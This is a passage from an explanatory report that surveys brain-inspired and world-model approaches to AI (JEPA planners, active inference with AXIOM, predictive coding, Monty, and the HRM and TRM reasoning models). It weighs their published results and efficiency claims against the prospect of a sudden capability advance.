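The second sequence is the best. A real planner usually generates hundreds of random sequences, keeps the best few, generates more that resemble them and repeats this several times. The robot then carries out only the first part of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again. It replans often because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

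The method assumes that if a situation's embedding is close to the goal's, the robot can easily reach the goal from there. That may be false, because a robot just behind a wall may look close to its goal and still have a long way to go. Destrade and colleagues trained the encoder so that distances between embeddings reflected the number of steps needed. This raised the success rate from 54 to 63 per cent in their maze and from 55 to 71 per cent in a harder version of a room divided by a wall.

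### Results on robots and in simulation

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the largest test of the idea on real robots. Assran and colleagues first trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. They then left the encoder unchanged and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. This data had no labels for which task the arm was doing or whether it had succeeded.

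They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a robot controller trained by imitation.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
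| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

These results are good for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the researchers helped it. For the last two tasks, they divided the job into steps by supplying two intermediate pictures as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

The same team compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. On one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. V-JEPA 2 also considered 8,000 candidate actions each time, compared with 800 for Cosmos, so it evaluated each candidate about 150 times as fast. It moved the cup successfully in 80 per cent of trials, while Cosmos never did. This supports LeCun's claim that generating pixels is wasteful. However, the team believed it was the first to report controlling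 a robot with Cosmos, and specialists might get better results with it.

An outsider could afford this kind of training. The researchers estimated that training directly on long, high-resolution clips would take about 60 years on a single data-centre chip. They cut that by a factor of 8.4 by using short, low-resolution clips for most of the run. That brought it down to about seven years on one chip, or about a month on 85 chips.

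Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel, which has 15 million parameters, in a few hours on one graphics card. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a competing model that uses a large pretrained encoder. The tasks are simple simulations, such as pushing a T-shaped block into position or moving a cube with a robot arm. The model's prediction error rose sharply when the researchers made an object jump to another place, but much less when they changed an object's colour, so the model seems to have learned something about how objects move.

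LeWorldModel does not always beat simpler methods. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems under the same conditions. LeWorldModel placed the T-shaped block correctly in 94 per cent of trials, compared with 75 per cent for a program that imitated recorded actions. On the cube task, LeWorldModel succeeded in 72 per cent of trials and the imitation program in 84 per cent.

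*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results from a model of about 17 million parameters. The model learns to predict the next embedding and to propose actions like those in its training recordings. The planner starts from these proposals instead of random actions and improves them. On tasks with a lot of physical contact, such as hanging up a tool, the success rate rose from 28.6 per cent for earlier JEPAs to 89.7 per cent. On longer tasks, where the goal lay 100 simulation steps away instead of the usual 25, it rose from 10.9 to 46.2 per cent.

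Much of this ability seems to come from imitation. On four of the tasks, LeWAM's proposals succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time without planning. Byrnes thinks imitation ties language models to existing human knowledge, so a JEPA that relies on it is less clearly a different kind of learner. Planning still helps, and some of the recordings came from random or unskilled behaviour, so LeWAM does more than copy experts.

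The advantage disappeared on a physical robot. Over three tasks with 30 trials each, LeWAM succeeded in 33.3 per cent of trials and Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, in 38.9 per cent. A much larger robot model, π0.5, succeeded in 28.9 per cent and used 13 times as many operations per decision. LeWAM acted without planning, so these trials tested its imitation more than its world model.

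### How far these tasks are from intellectual work

All of these tasks involve moving visible things into a visible arrangement, usually within a few dozen steps. Fu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and each robot. The experiments included nothing like writing an essay, designing a drug trial or finding a bug in a large program.

The goal picture is a particular obstacle because a mathematician cannot supply a picture of the proof they want, as someone could with a cup on a shelf. LeCun's broader plan allows for other kinds of goal. In slides for a talk at MIT, LeCun (2023) described reasoning and planning as "energy minimization", meaning a search for the answer that scores lowest on some measure of badness. For a proof, that measure might come from a proof checker. The robot experiments do not show whether such a search would work on abstract problems.

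JEPAs have so far relied on other models to handle language. V-JEPA 2 did well at answering questions about videos, but only after Assran and colleagues connected it to a language model. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) replaced the goal picture with a written instruction, which an existing network turned into numbers. A JEPA can therefore be a useful part of a system that understands language, even if the JEPA itself has not learned language.

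This also makes the method's efficiency hard to judge. An efficiency edge, or gain in compute efficiency over the best existing method, can only be measured on a capability that both methods have, and JEPAs and leading language models share few. LeWorldModel trained in a few hours on one GPU, which shows that simple control tasks take little compute to learn, but not that general intelligence would.

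### Where the models fail

Small changes in a scene's appearance can make a world model's plans fail. In the *stable-worldmodel* tests by Maes and colleagues, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8 per cent of the time on one version of the block-pushing task. Its success rate fell to 12 per cent when they changed the colour of the object doing the pushing, and to 6 per cent when they changed the colour of the background. The paper, which LeCun co-wrote, calls current world models "still brittle". The finding is in tension with the claim that a JEPA ignores irrelevant detail. Such a network learns to ignore the kinds of detail that varied during training, and it may be unable to handle a colour that was not in its training data.

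Some of this can be repaired. *Flow-JEPA* (2026) found the same weakness in another test and reduced it by having the model predict whole future sequences instead of one step at a time. *AdaJEPA* (2026) let the model keep learning slightly during use, which helped when the lighting, shapes or physics of the simulation changed. Training on more varied video may also help. The V-JEPA networks that Alrasheed and colleagues tested had trained on vast amounts of it, and they handled snow, blur and missing patches comparatively well.

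A second kind of failure comes from the training goal itself. The easiest parts of the next frame to predict are those that stay the same, such as the wallpaper. *H-JEPA* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the embedding records only the background. The embedding is constant within each recording, which makes the prediction perfect, but it differs between recordings, so penalties against collapse may not detect the problem. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable* reports a similar failure in practice. In a scene where few objects moved, LeWorldModel's embeddings hardly changed with the robot's actions, and the objects' positions could not be recovered from them. The paper fixed this by training the network to infer, from two successive embeddings, which action had taken place between them. This rewards the encoder for recording what the robot can affect.

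Speed is harder to capture. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that many JEPAs predict the embedding of a single still frame, which does not show how fast anything is moving. A bigger network or longer training cannot add information that the target lacks. Destrade and colleagues avoided this problem in their maze by giving the encoder the speed as a separate input, but a robot watching a stranger throw a ball is not given the ball's speed.

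A model that predicts well may still plan badly. Maes and colleagues found that the size of the prediction error was a poor indicator of whether a plan would succeed. *Stuck in Place* (2026), a study of planners that stop before reaching the goal, cites earlier work in which JEPAs ranked possible actions in the wrong order, a mistake that frequent replanning had hidden.

None of these failures rules the approach out. The models are tiny, most of the papers propose a repair, and the repairs often work. But the method is far from finished, unless the problems these separate repairs address turn out to share a simple cause.

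### AMI Labs and LeCun's view of takeoff

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs, the start-up LeCun left Meta for in late 2025, has raised $1.03 billion. That is a lot of money for a company outside the leading labs, and it makes the approach much less obscure than the neglected method in Byrnes's scenario.

AMI has said little about when it expects results. At a conference in September 2026, Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models, who worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase". He did not discuss product plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. The main published results come from outside AMI. Meta developed V-JEPA 2, and university researchers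 led the work on LeWorldModel and LeWAM.

This openness makes a long secret lead less likely, at least for now. LeWorldModel appeared with its code in March 2026. By October another team had built on it and raised the average success rate across ten simulated tasks from 50.9 to 93.5 per cent. A company that made the decisive improvement in private could still get ahead, but its rivals would start from much of the same published work.

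Few researchers work on this approach. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classified 163 papers that built world models and found only five JEPAs. The survey concentrated on models that generate images or video, so it probably undercounts those that don't, such as JEPAs. Most work on world models uses other methods, including reinforcement-learning systems such as Dreamer, which learn to act by practising inside their own predictions.

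LeCun does not expect human-level AI to arrive as a sudden event, and his design fits that view. The world model is one of several modules, alongside others for perception and for setting up the system for each task, and researchers can improve each one separately. Someone who accepts his method could still expect a jump, for example if they thought the other modules would be easy to build once the world model worked, but LeCun does not make that claim.

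### What would show that the approach scales

The evidence on scale so far is encouraging but narrow. Assran and colleagues increased their encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters and their training set from 2 million to 22 million videos, and trained for longer, using longer and sharper clips. Average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 4 percentage points, to 88.2 per cent. In a separate test of predicting what a cook would do one second later, the larger encoder scored 38.0 and the smaller one 32.7. These tests measure recognition and very short-range prediction, so they don't show that a larger model can plan further ahead.

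Jiang reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts anyone knows what a world model has to contain, or whether a good internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. To answer her, researchers would need to train a series of JEPAs using the same recipe and steadily more computation, and show that success on long, unfamiliar tasks rises predictably. The same model would also have to work in a new building, with a new camera and with goals given in words.

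Even that would only show that the method can produce a good robot. The decisive result would be a model of this kind that learned an intellectual job, such as repairing unfamiliar software, without relying on an attached language model for the skill. If it also needed only a small fraction of the training compute that a language model needs to do the job equally well, LeCun's method would have the efficiency advantage that a sudden advance requires.

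## Active inference

LeCun's planner needs a goal from outside, such as a photograph of the finished task. In active inference, goals are part of the agent's own model of the world. Active inference is a theory of the brain that engineers also use to build agents. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed it from his free-energy principle, which holds that a living thing has to keep itself within a narrow range of conditions. It does this by behaving as if it had a model of what causes its sensations and tried to avoid sensations that are improbable under that model. For example, a fish expects to be in water, so it finds dry land very surprising and struggles to get back.

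Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a sensation. A language model's penalty for each token is calculated the same way. In pretraining, a language model can lower its penalty only by predicting better, but an active-inference agent can also act to bring what happens next closer to what it expected.

### Free energy as a limit on surprise

An agent usually can't calculate its surprise exactly, because it would have to add up every possible hidden cause of what it sees. It minimises an upper limit instead, the variational free energy:

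F = −log p(o) + D( q(s) ‖ p(s | o) )

- o is what the agent observes, and s is the hidden state of the world.
- p(o) is the probability the model gave to the observation, so −log p(o) is the surprise.
- q(s) is what the agent now believes about the hidden state.
- p(s | o) is what it would believe if it applied probability theory perfectly.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two beliefs are. It is zero when they agree and never negative.

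The two terms are hard to compute separately, but a program can compute their sum, which equals the average of log q(s) − log p(o, s) over the agent's beliefs.

Suppose an agent faces two doors. The good door has a prize behind it three times in four and the bad door one time in four, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It opens the left door and finds a prize. Under its model, this had a probability of one half, so the surprise is 1 bit. If the agent still thinks the two doors are equally likely to be the good one, D is 0.21 bits and F is 1.21 bits. Given the prize, the probability that the left door is the good one is three quarters. Once the agent believes this, F falls to 1 bit. To lower F further in future, the agent has to learn a better model or choose its actions well.

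### Reading the note before opening a door

To choose actions, the agent compares plans by their expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[ log p(o | C) ] − E[ D( q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π) ) ]

Here π is a plan, C is the agent's preferences, and E is the average over what the agent thinks might happen. The first term favors plans that lead to preferred outcomes, which the theory treats as outcomes the agent expects. The second favors plans that would give the agent information by producing observations that change its beliefs. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G.

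Suppose the agent in the two-door example has not opened either door and can first read a note that shows which one has the prize. Reading the note takes one step, and opening a door ends the game. Only differences in preference affect the choice, so it is enough to assume that a prize is worth 2 bits more than an empty room and that each step of delay subtracts 0.2 bits.

| Plan | Expected utility | Information gain | G |
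|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door now | ½ × 2 = 1 | 0.19 | −1.19 |
| Read the note, then open the left door | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 | −1.8 |

The figures for the right door are the same. Opening a door without reading the note gives a little information, because a prize suggests that the door was the good one, but the note shows for certain which door is good. The agent therefore reads the note first. If the note says the right door is good, the agent plans again and opens it. This earns it 1.3 on average, compared with 1 for guessing. Without the information term, it would have guessed, because 1 is more than 0.8.

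A better planner would not need the information term here. It could evaluate the plan "read the note and open whichever door it names", calculate that it is worth 1.3, and choose it for the prize alone. The term helps planners that compare fixed sequences of actions, and agents that have too little knowledge to predict how information will be useful.

### How AXIOM learns a game

Supporters of active inference expect it to need far less data and computing power than deep learning. An agent that keeps track of its own uncertainty can seek out the experiences it would learn most from. If it assumes from the start that the world contains objects, it doesn't have to learn from millions of pixels that a ball is a single object. Its model can start small and grow when something new appears. The agent can update this model with a short calculation after each frame, whereas deep learning makes many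 small adjustments to a whole network, often while replaying stored experience.

The strongest test of these claims comes from VERSES AI, a company where Friston was chief scientist. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-part agent that learns simple video games from the screen without a neural network. Other researchers use related mathematics to train neural networks, a method called predictive coding.

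1. The first assigns each pixel to one of up to 32 objects and records each object's position, velocity, colour and size.
2. The second sorts objects into types by colour and shape.
3. The third describes movement with simple rules, such as falling, sliding or bouncing, which all objects share.
4. The fourth learns which rule applies and what reward follows, given the object's type, whatever is nearest to it and the player's action.

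When no existing component explains a new observation well enough, the program adds a new one. Every 500 frames it also tries merging similar components in the fourth part, and keeps each merger that doesn't make its predictions worse. In a game like Breakout, AXIOM might first learn a separate rule for each place where the ball hits the bottom of the screen and it loses a point. Merging these rules gives it a general one that also covers places where the ball has never landed.

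AXIOM plans much as a JEPA does, by comparing 512 imagined sequences of actions, each 32 steps long.

### Results on ten small games

VERSES built ten games for the test, with help from a language model. The games include simplified versions of Pong (Bounce), Breakout (Impact) and Freeway (Cross), and all use plain shapes in single colours. The test compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a world-model agent, and BBF, a deep-learning agent known for learning Atari games from little experience. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table gives total rewards over all those steps, averaged over ten runs.

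| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without the information term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

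AXIOM beat both rivals on six games and tied with one of them on two. It did worse than both on Cross and Drive, although Heins and colleagues describe its scores as higher or on par in every game. Its lead was very large on Gold and Hunt. When the researchers gave the rivals 100,000 steps on these two games, BBF caught up on Hunt, but neither rival reached AXIOM's level on Gold.

AXIOM also used less computation than DreamerV3, but how much less is uncertain. VERSES AI's *Mastering Gameworld 10k in Minutes with the AXIOM ‘Digital Brain’*, a white paper for general readers, reports that AXIOM reached competent play in 0.16 hours on a data-centre chip, compared with 6.23 hours for DreamerV3 and 0.58 for BBF. That would make AXIOM 39 times as efficient as DreamerV3 and 3.6 times as efficient as BBF.

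However, AXIOM took 3,175 steps to become competent, so 0.16 hours implies about 0.18 seconds a step. The timings in the research paper add up to between 0.27 and 0.55 seconds, and Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025) got an average of 0.47 seconds when they reran the experiment in *Verses' AXIOM*. At that speed, AXIOM's efficiency advantage falls to roughly 15-fold over DreamerV3 and only 1.4-fold over BBF. The advantage is larger on Gold, where the rivals never caught up, but playing these games is very far from general intelligence.

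### How much the built-in knowledge helped

The white paper lists the assumptions built into AXIOM before it plays. The world consists of objects, which keep the same colour and shape and keep moving in the same direction until they hit something. They affect each other only when close together, and they can leave the screen or reappear elsewhere. The same company wrote both the assumptions and the games, and the games fit the assumptions well.

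No experiment in the paper removes the object assumptions, so the paper doesn't show how much of AXIOM's lead they explain. One experiment does show the effect of adding a little more built-in knowledge. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects must be to affect each other. When the researchers set this distance by hand, the average score rose on nine of the ten games, for example from −68 to −18 on Cross and from 180 to 234 on Explode. Without merging components, scores fell sharply on some games, such as from 190 to 45 on Gold.

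The information term, the part most specific to active inference, contributed much less. Without it, AXIOM's average score was higher on eight games, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The term encourages an agent to repeat a collision to learn from it, which loses points. The score on Cross is misleading, however, because the agent without the term stopped trying to cross the road after a few collisions. Heins and colleagues expect the term to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find.

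One objection is that expected free energy is a new name for an old idea, since reinforcement learning researchers have long given agents a bonus for exploring. Supporters answer that their theory derives the bonus and measures it in the same units as reward, so nobody has to choose how heavily to weight it. But AXIOM's designers chose a weight of 0.1 for its information term, which rewards exploration.

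A better defence of the built-in assumptions is that they are broad. Experiments suggest that infants also expect objects to persist and move smoothly, and building in an assumption that holds nearly everywhere is not cheating. But neural networks can use such assumptions too. Heins and colleagues cite several that learn faster when they represent a scene as objects. A fair test would give DreamerV3 the same list of objects that AXIOM extracts from the screen. If most of AXIOM's lead then disappeared, frontier labs could get the benefit without adopting active inference.

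### Outside checks and harder tests

Deshpande and colleagues got nearly the same scores for AXIOM as the original paper, and found that it beat DreamerV3 on seven games. They call their work independent, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES, and the other two worked for Soothsayer Analytics, a consultancy. According to a headline listed by MarketBeat, VERSES signed Soothsayer as the first reseller of its product on 16 June 2025, less than three weeks after the original paper appeared. The rerun is good evidence that the code produces the published scores, but weak evidence of how AXIOM would perform on other games.

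Before AXIOM, VERSES worked on Atari games, a standard test. Despite its title, the company's *Achieving Human-Level Atari Gameplay with Object-Centric Priors and Active Inference* gives scores only for Pong, and these varied considerably between runs. The company planned to leave out games with very rare rewards or long storylines. It later argued that Atari games are a poor test because they reward tricks, such as exploiting unrealistic bounces. This argument has some merit, but the AXIOM paper gives another reason for avoiding the games. The researchers had to design AXIOM's assumptions by hand, and they hoped to move on to Atari and Minecraft once a program could work out such assumptions from data.

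Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* adds that the company was applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. A strong score there would be better evidence than any result on VERSES's own games, because people outside the company designed the tasks.

### Scaling up, and whether the principle can be wrong

Exact inference quickly becomes impossible as the number of objects grows. Ten objects that could each be any of ten types have 10^10 possible combinations. AXIOM avoids this by treating its beliefs about each object as independent and linking objects only through a few features, such as the distance to the nearest one. It also samples plans, because three possible actions over 32 steps give about 2 × 10^15 of them. These shortcuts work on small games, but the computation needed still rises with the complexity of the scene. In the rerun by Deshpande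 and colleagues, AXIOM needed 0.86 seconds a step on Cross, which is full of cars, and 0.30 on Impact. It is unclear what would correspond to objects and distances in a legal contract or a large program.

Critics of the free-energy principle also complain that no observation could refute it. They ask why an agent that minimises surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark room. Friston's answer is that animals don't expect to live in dark rooms, so staying in one would surprise them. That answers the question, but it also shows how flexible the principle is, since almost any behaviour avoids surprise for an agent with suitable expectations. Supporters reply that the principle is a mathematical framework, and that experiments test the particular models people build with it. This is reasonable, but it means AXIOM's success is evidence for its design and provides little evidence about whether the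 brain works this way.

### VERSES in 2026 and the prospect of a sudden advance

VERSES ran out of money before it could take AXIOM much further. VERSES AI (2026) announced in February that both founders had resigned. On 18 June, after four months of failed fundraising, VERSES AI (2026) said it would end all its AI research and had accepted Friston's resignation. Its shares stopped trading the next day, when the company was worth about 3.7 million Canadian dollars, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). The company blamed a lack of capital, market conditions, the state of its product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Its failure doesn't refute active inference, and because AXIOM's code is public, other groups can continue the work, though without VERSES's funding.

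Friston called AXIOM a "natural and efficient new paradigm" in a statement that VERSES AI published in June 2025. He was describing only the method. In its white paper, VERSES promises cheaper and more reliable AI on ordinary devices but does not forecast a sharp takeoff.

Active inference would become a serious candidate for the source of a sudden advance if an agent worked out its own assumptions and then learned tasks its designers had not chosen, including some that involve language or software. Like LeCun's method, it would also need a large efficiency advantage that held as tasks became harder. A first step would be to run one unchanged version of AXIOM on the full set of Atari games, including those with rare rewards.

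## Learning rules and architectures taken from the brain

Unlike AXIOM's designers, many researchers keep the neural network but make its learning rules or connections more like the brain's. If those features explain the brain's efficiency, copying them should make training cheaper.

### How backpropagation assigns blame

When a network makes a mistake, the training program has to work out how much each connection contributed to it. Nearly all deep learning does this with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back one layer at a time.

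In a chain of three units, the first has an activity of 1. A connection of strength 1 links it to the middle unit, and a connection of strength 2 links the middle unit to the last. The output is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. If the right answer is 7, the error is 5. The second connection multiplies an activity of 1, so its correction is 5 × 1 = 5. The second connection also doubles any change from the first, so the first connection's correction is 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of each correction to that connection's strength. The strengths become 2 and 2.5, and the next output is 1 × 2 × 2.5 = 5.

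Many neuroscientists doubt that neurons use backpropagation. To adjust one connection, backpropagation uses the strengths of connections further along, and a synapse has no known way to read those. The network also has to store its earlier activity until the error arrives, while real neurons keep firing. This problem is worse for networks that run over many time steps, because they have to store every intermediate state. The brain might still use a rough version of backpropagation, since small networks can learn even when errors travel back through fixed random connections.

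### Local rules and predictive coding

A local rule changes a connection using only information available at its two ends. The oldest is the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. In the chain above, a Hebbian rule with the same learning rate would add 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 to the first connection and 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2 to the second, whether the right answer was 7 or 0. Such a rule can find patterns that occur together, but it can't correct a mistake. Adding a reward signal that reaches every connection helps, but the signal doesn't show which connection contributed to the result, so learning gets slower as the network grows.

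Predictive coding gives each unit an error of its own. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) traces the idea to a 1999 model of processing in the brain by Rao and Ballard, and its use for training networks to a 2017 paper by Whittington and Bogacz. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. When the method is used to learn answers from inputs, the input sits at the top and the answer at the bottom. For the three-unit chain, the errors are:

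e₁ = x₁ − w₁x₀ and e₂ = x₂ − w₂x₁

Here x₀, x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the three units from top to bottom, and w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths. The program fixes x₀ at 1 and x₂ at the right answer, 7. It then changes x₁ by a tenth of w₂e₂ − e₁ at each step until the two errors balance.

| | Middle unit, x₁ | e₁ | e₂ | w₂e₂ − e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| After one step | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
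| After two steps | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Settled | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The connections change only at this point, each by the learning rate times the error below it times the activity above it. The first connection grows by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 and the second by 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3. Their strengths are now 1.2 and 2.3, so the chain's next output is 2.76, which is closer to 7 than the original 2.

The final change is local, but the settling is only partly local, because the middle unit's movement depends on w₂. The brain would therefore need a backward connection whose strength matches the forward one. A Hebbian rule could keep the two matched, because both connect the same pair of units.

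Predictive coding networks were shallow for a long time. The 2024 benchmark paper called scalability the field's most important open problem and criticized researchers' avoidance of it. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) then trained such networks with up to 128 layers. They reported competitive accuracy with little tuning, but only on simple classification tasks. The added depth is a real advance, but it is still very far from training a language model.

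Predictive coding doesn't save computation on ordinary chips. If all the layers settle at once, an error moves back one layer per step, so it needs about 127 steps to cross a 128-layer network. Each step takes roughly as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, which is all backpropagation needs for a whole update, so predictive coding would use about a hundred times as many operations. Hardware that lets every unit settle in parallel, as neurons do, could reduce the time and energy, but an outsider with a few graphics cards doesn't have it.

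### Monty and the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, copies the layout of the cortex. Hawkins thinks that each cortical column, a narrow vertical unit of the cortex, learns models of whole objects. Each learning module in the project's program, Monty, corresponds to a column. It receives input from a small patch of an object, together with the patch's position, and stores the input at that position on a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object, Monty moves its sensor and rules out the objects and orientations that don't fit. Several modules can vote to reach an answer sooner. Storing a new point takes one Hebbian-like step, so Monty can learn a new object without retraining on the old ones.

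In 2025 the project tested Monty on identifying 77 simulated household objects and their orientation. The baseline was a vision transformer, which processes images using the same family of network as language models. Monty needed many orders of magnitude fewer operations to learn the task. However, it has built-in code for measuring the direction and curvature of a surface, and it always receives its sensor's position, while the transformer had to learn any equivalent from examples. Counting the transformer's pretraining makes the gap even larger, but that pretraining also teaches it about thousands of other kinds of object. Like AXIOM's results, Monty's show how much a good built-in description of the world can reduce the learning needed for a task that fits it.

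### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The closest an outsider has come so far to a surprise was in June 2025, when Sapient Intelligence, a research lab in Singapore, released *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters, trained on about a thousand examples and no text. HRM scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer each rule from a few examples, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Discussion of the paper on X drew more than 4 million views.

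The design has a fast module and a slow one.

1. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow module's state stays fixed.
2. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result.
3. The network repeats both steps, then reads an answer from the slow module.
4. An outer loop feeds both states back in and starts again, up to 16 times. During training, the program corrects the network after every pass.

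Wang and colleagues compared this to regions of the brain that work at different speeds. As a shortcut in training, they sent errors back through only the last update of each module, instead of through every update. They argued that this used less memory and was closer to what neurons could do.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then checked the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on 100 hidden puzzles, which the testers considered impressive for such a small model. They also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it came within about five percentage points of HRM, even though HRM used more computation. The outer loop mattered far more. One extra pass raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it.

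ARC Prize also found that most of HRM's ability came from training on the test puzzles' own worked examples. The training data included these examples, though not the answers, and when the testers removed all the other puzzles from it, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. The network identifies each puzzle by a number, which it looks up in a large table of learned values, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from training. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted about 449 million parameters in this table. The widely cited figure of 27 million parameters excludes the table, which holds 94 per cent of the parameters adjusted in training.

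Four months after HRM appeared, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung's Montreal lab, published a simpler and better version in *Less is More*. It replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network that alternates between improving a set of working notes and improving an answer. This Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters, plus a similar table, and scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. Training took about three days on four H100s, which would cost less than $600 at $2 per chip-hour.

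In tests on difficult Sudoku puzzles, TRM solved 87.4 per cent and HRM solved 55 per cent. TRM's score fell to 82.4 per cent when it used separate networks for the fast and slow updates, and to 56.5 per cent when it used HRM's training shortcut. The biggest gain therefore came from replacing that shortcut, the more brain-like learning rule, with ordinary backpropagation through a full cycle of updates.

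Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues retrained these models with matched data and evaluation in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026). Their comparison also included a later looped transformer from *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) and a model of their own. They concluded that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed.

| Model | Hard Sudoku | ARC-AGI-1, two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without repetition | 18.3% | 33.5% |
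| HRM | 50.0% | 40.3% |
| TRM | 87.4% | 44.6% |
| Universal Reasoning Model | 77.6% | 53.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 98.4% | 59.5% |

Repetition makes a large difference on Sudoku, where the solver has to keep checking and revising, and a smaller one on ARC-AGI-1. Even the best of these ARC-AGI-1 scores is below the 66.7 per cent that Jolicoeur-Martineau listed in 2025 for Grok-4, a general language model.

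One part of the original idea, working at two speeds, has held up better. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges the notes and the answer into a single state in which some numbers change quickly and others slowly. The model reads its answer only from the slow ones. It beat TRM's published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4 points. Jolicoeur-Martineau had earlier tried a single state without the mixture of speeds, and it did much worse than TRM on Sudoku. Glass and colleagues think the slow numbers help by making it harder for the network to memorise its training data. Two speeds may therefore be useful, but for a different reason from the one Sapient proposed, which was to divide planning from detail.

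### From puzzles to language

Sapient has since applied its design to text. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with a billion parameters, trained in 46 hours on 16 H100s for about $1,500. The model scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, close to open models that used 96 to 432 times as much training compute. This looks like the kind of efficiency advantage that a sudden advance would need.

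Most of the saving, however, came from the way Sapient set up the training task. The company trained the model only on questions and answers, and penalised it only for errors in the answers. It also let the model process each word of the question using the whole question, whereas an ordinary language model uses only the words before it. The paper reports results as these changes are added one at a time, with training compute kept the same.

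| Model and training method | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6% |
| Transformer, predicting answers only | 47.7% |
| The same, using the whole question at once | 53.2% |
| HRM, with both changes | 60.7% |

The two changes to training added 12.6 points, and the HRM design added 7.6. A larger, three-billion-parameter transformer reached 56.7 per cent with the same data and about the same compute, which reduces the design's advantage to 4 points. That transformer came within 1.3 points of Llama 3.2, a Meta model of the same size that used about 150 times as much compute. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the data and the training goal, which also work with an ordinary network.

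The $1,500 also leaves out the cost of training the other models that generated some of the answers in the training data. Questions and answers also resemble the tests more closely than the general web text used to train most language models. The experiment still shows that an outsider can build a useful small model cheaply. But training it took a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 operations, and Sapient has not shown that the advantage lasts at larger sizes.

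Sapient Intelligence's later product, PRAXIST, is an AI agent for research and development. The company reports that PRAXIST won 49 gold medals in 75 machine-learning competitions with about $3,000 of model costs, while Anthropic's Claude Code won 34 with $38,000. The comparison is between complete agents, so it doesn't isolate any benefit from a brain-like design.

### Dragon Hatchling

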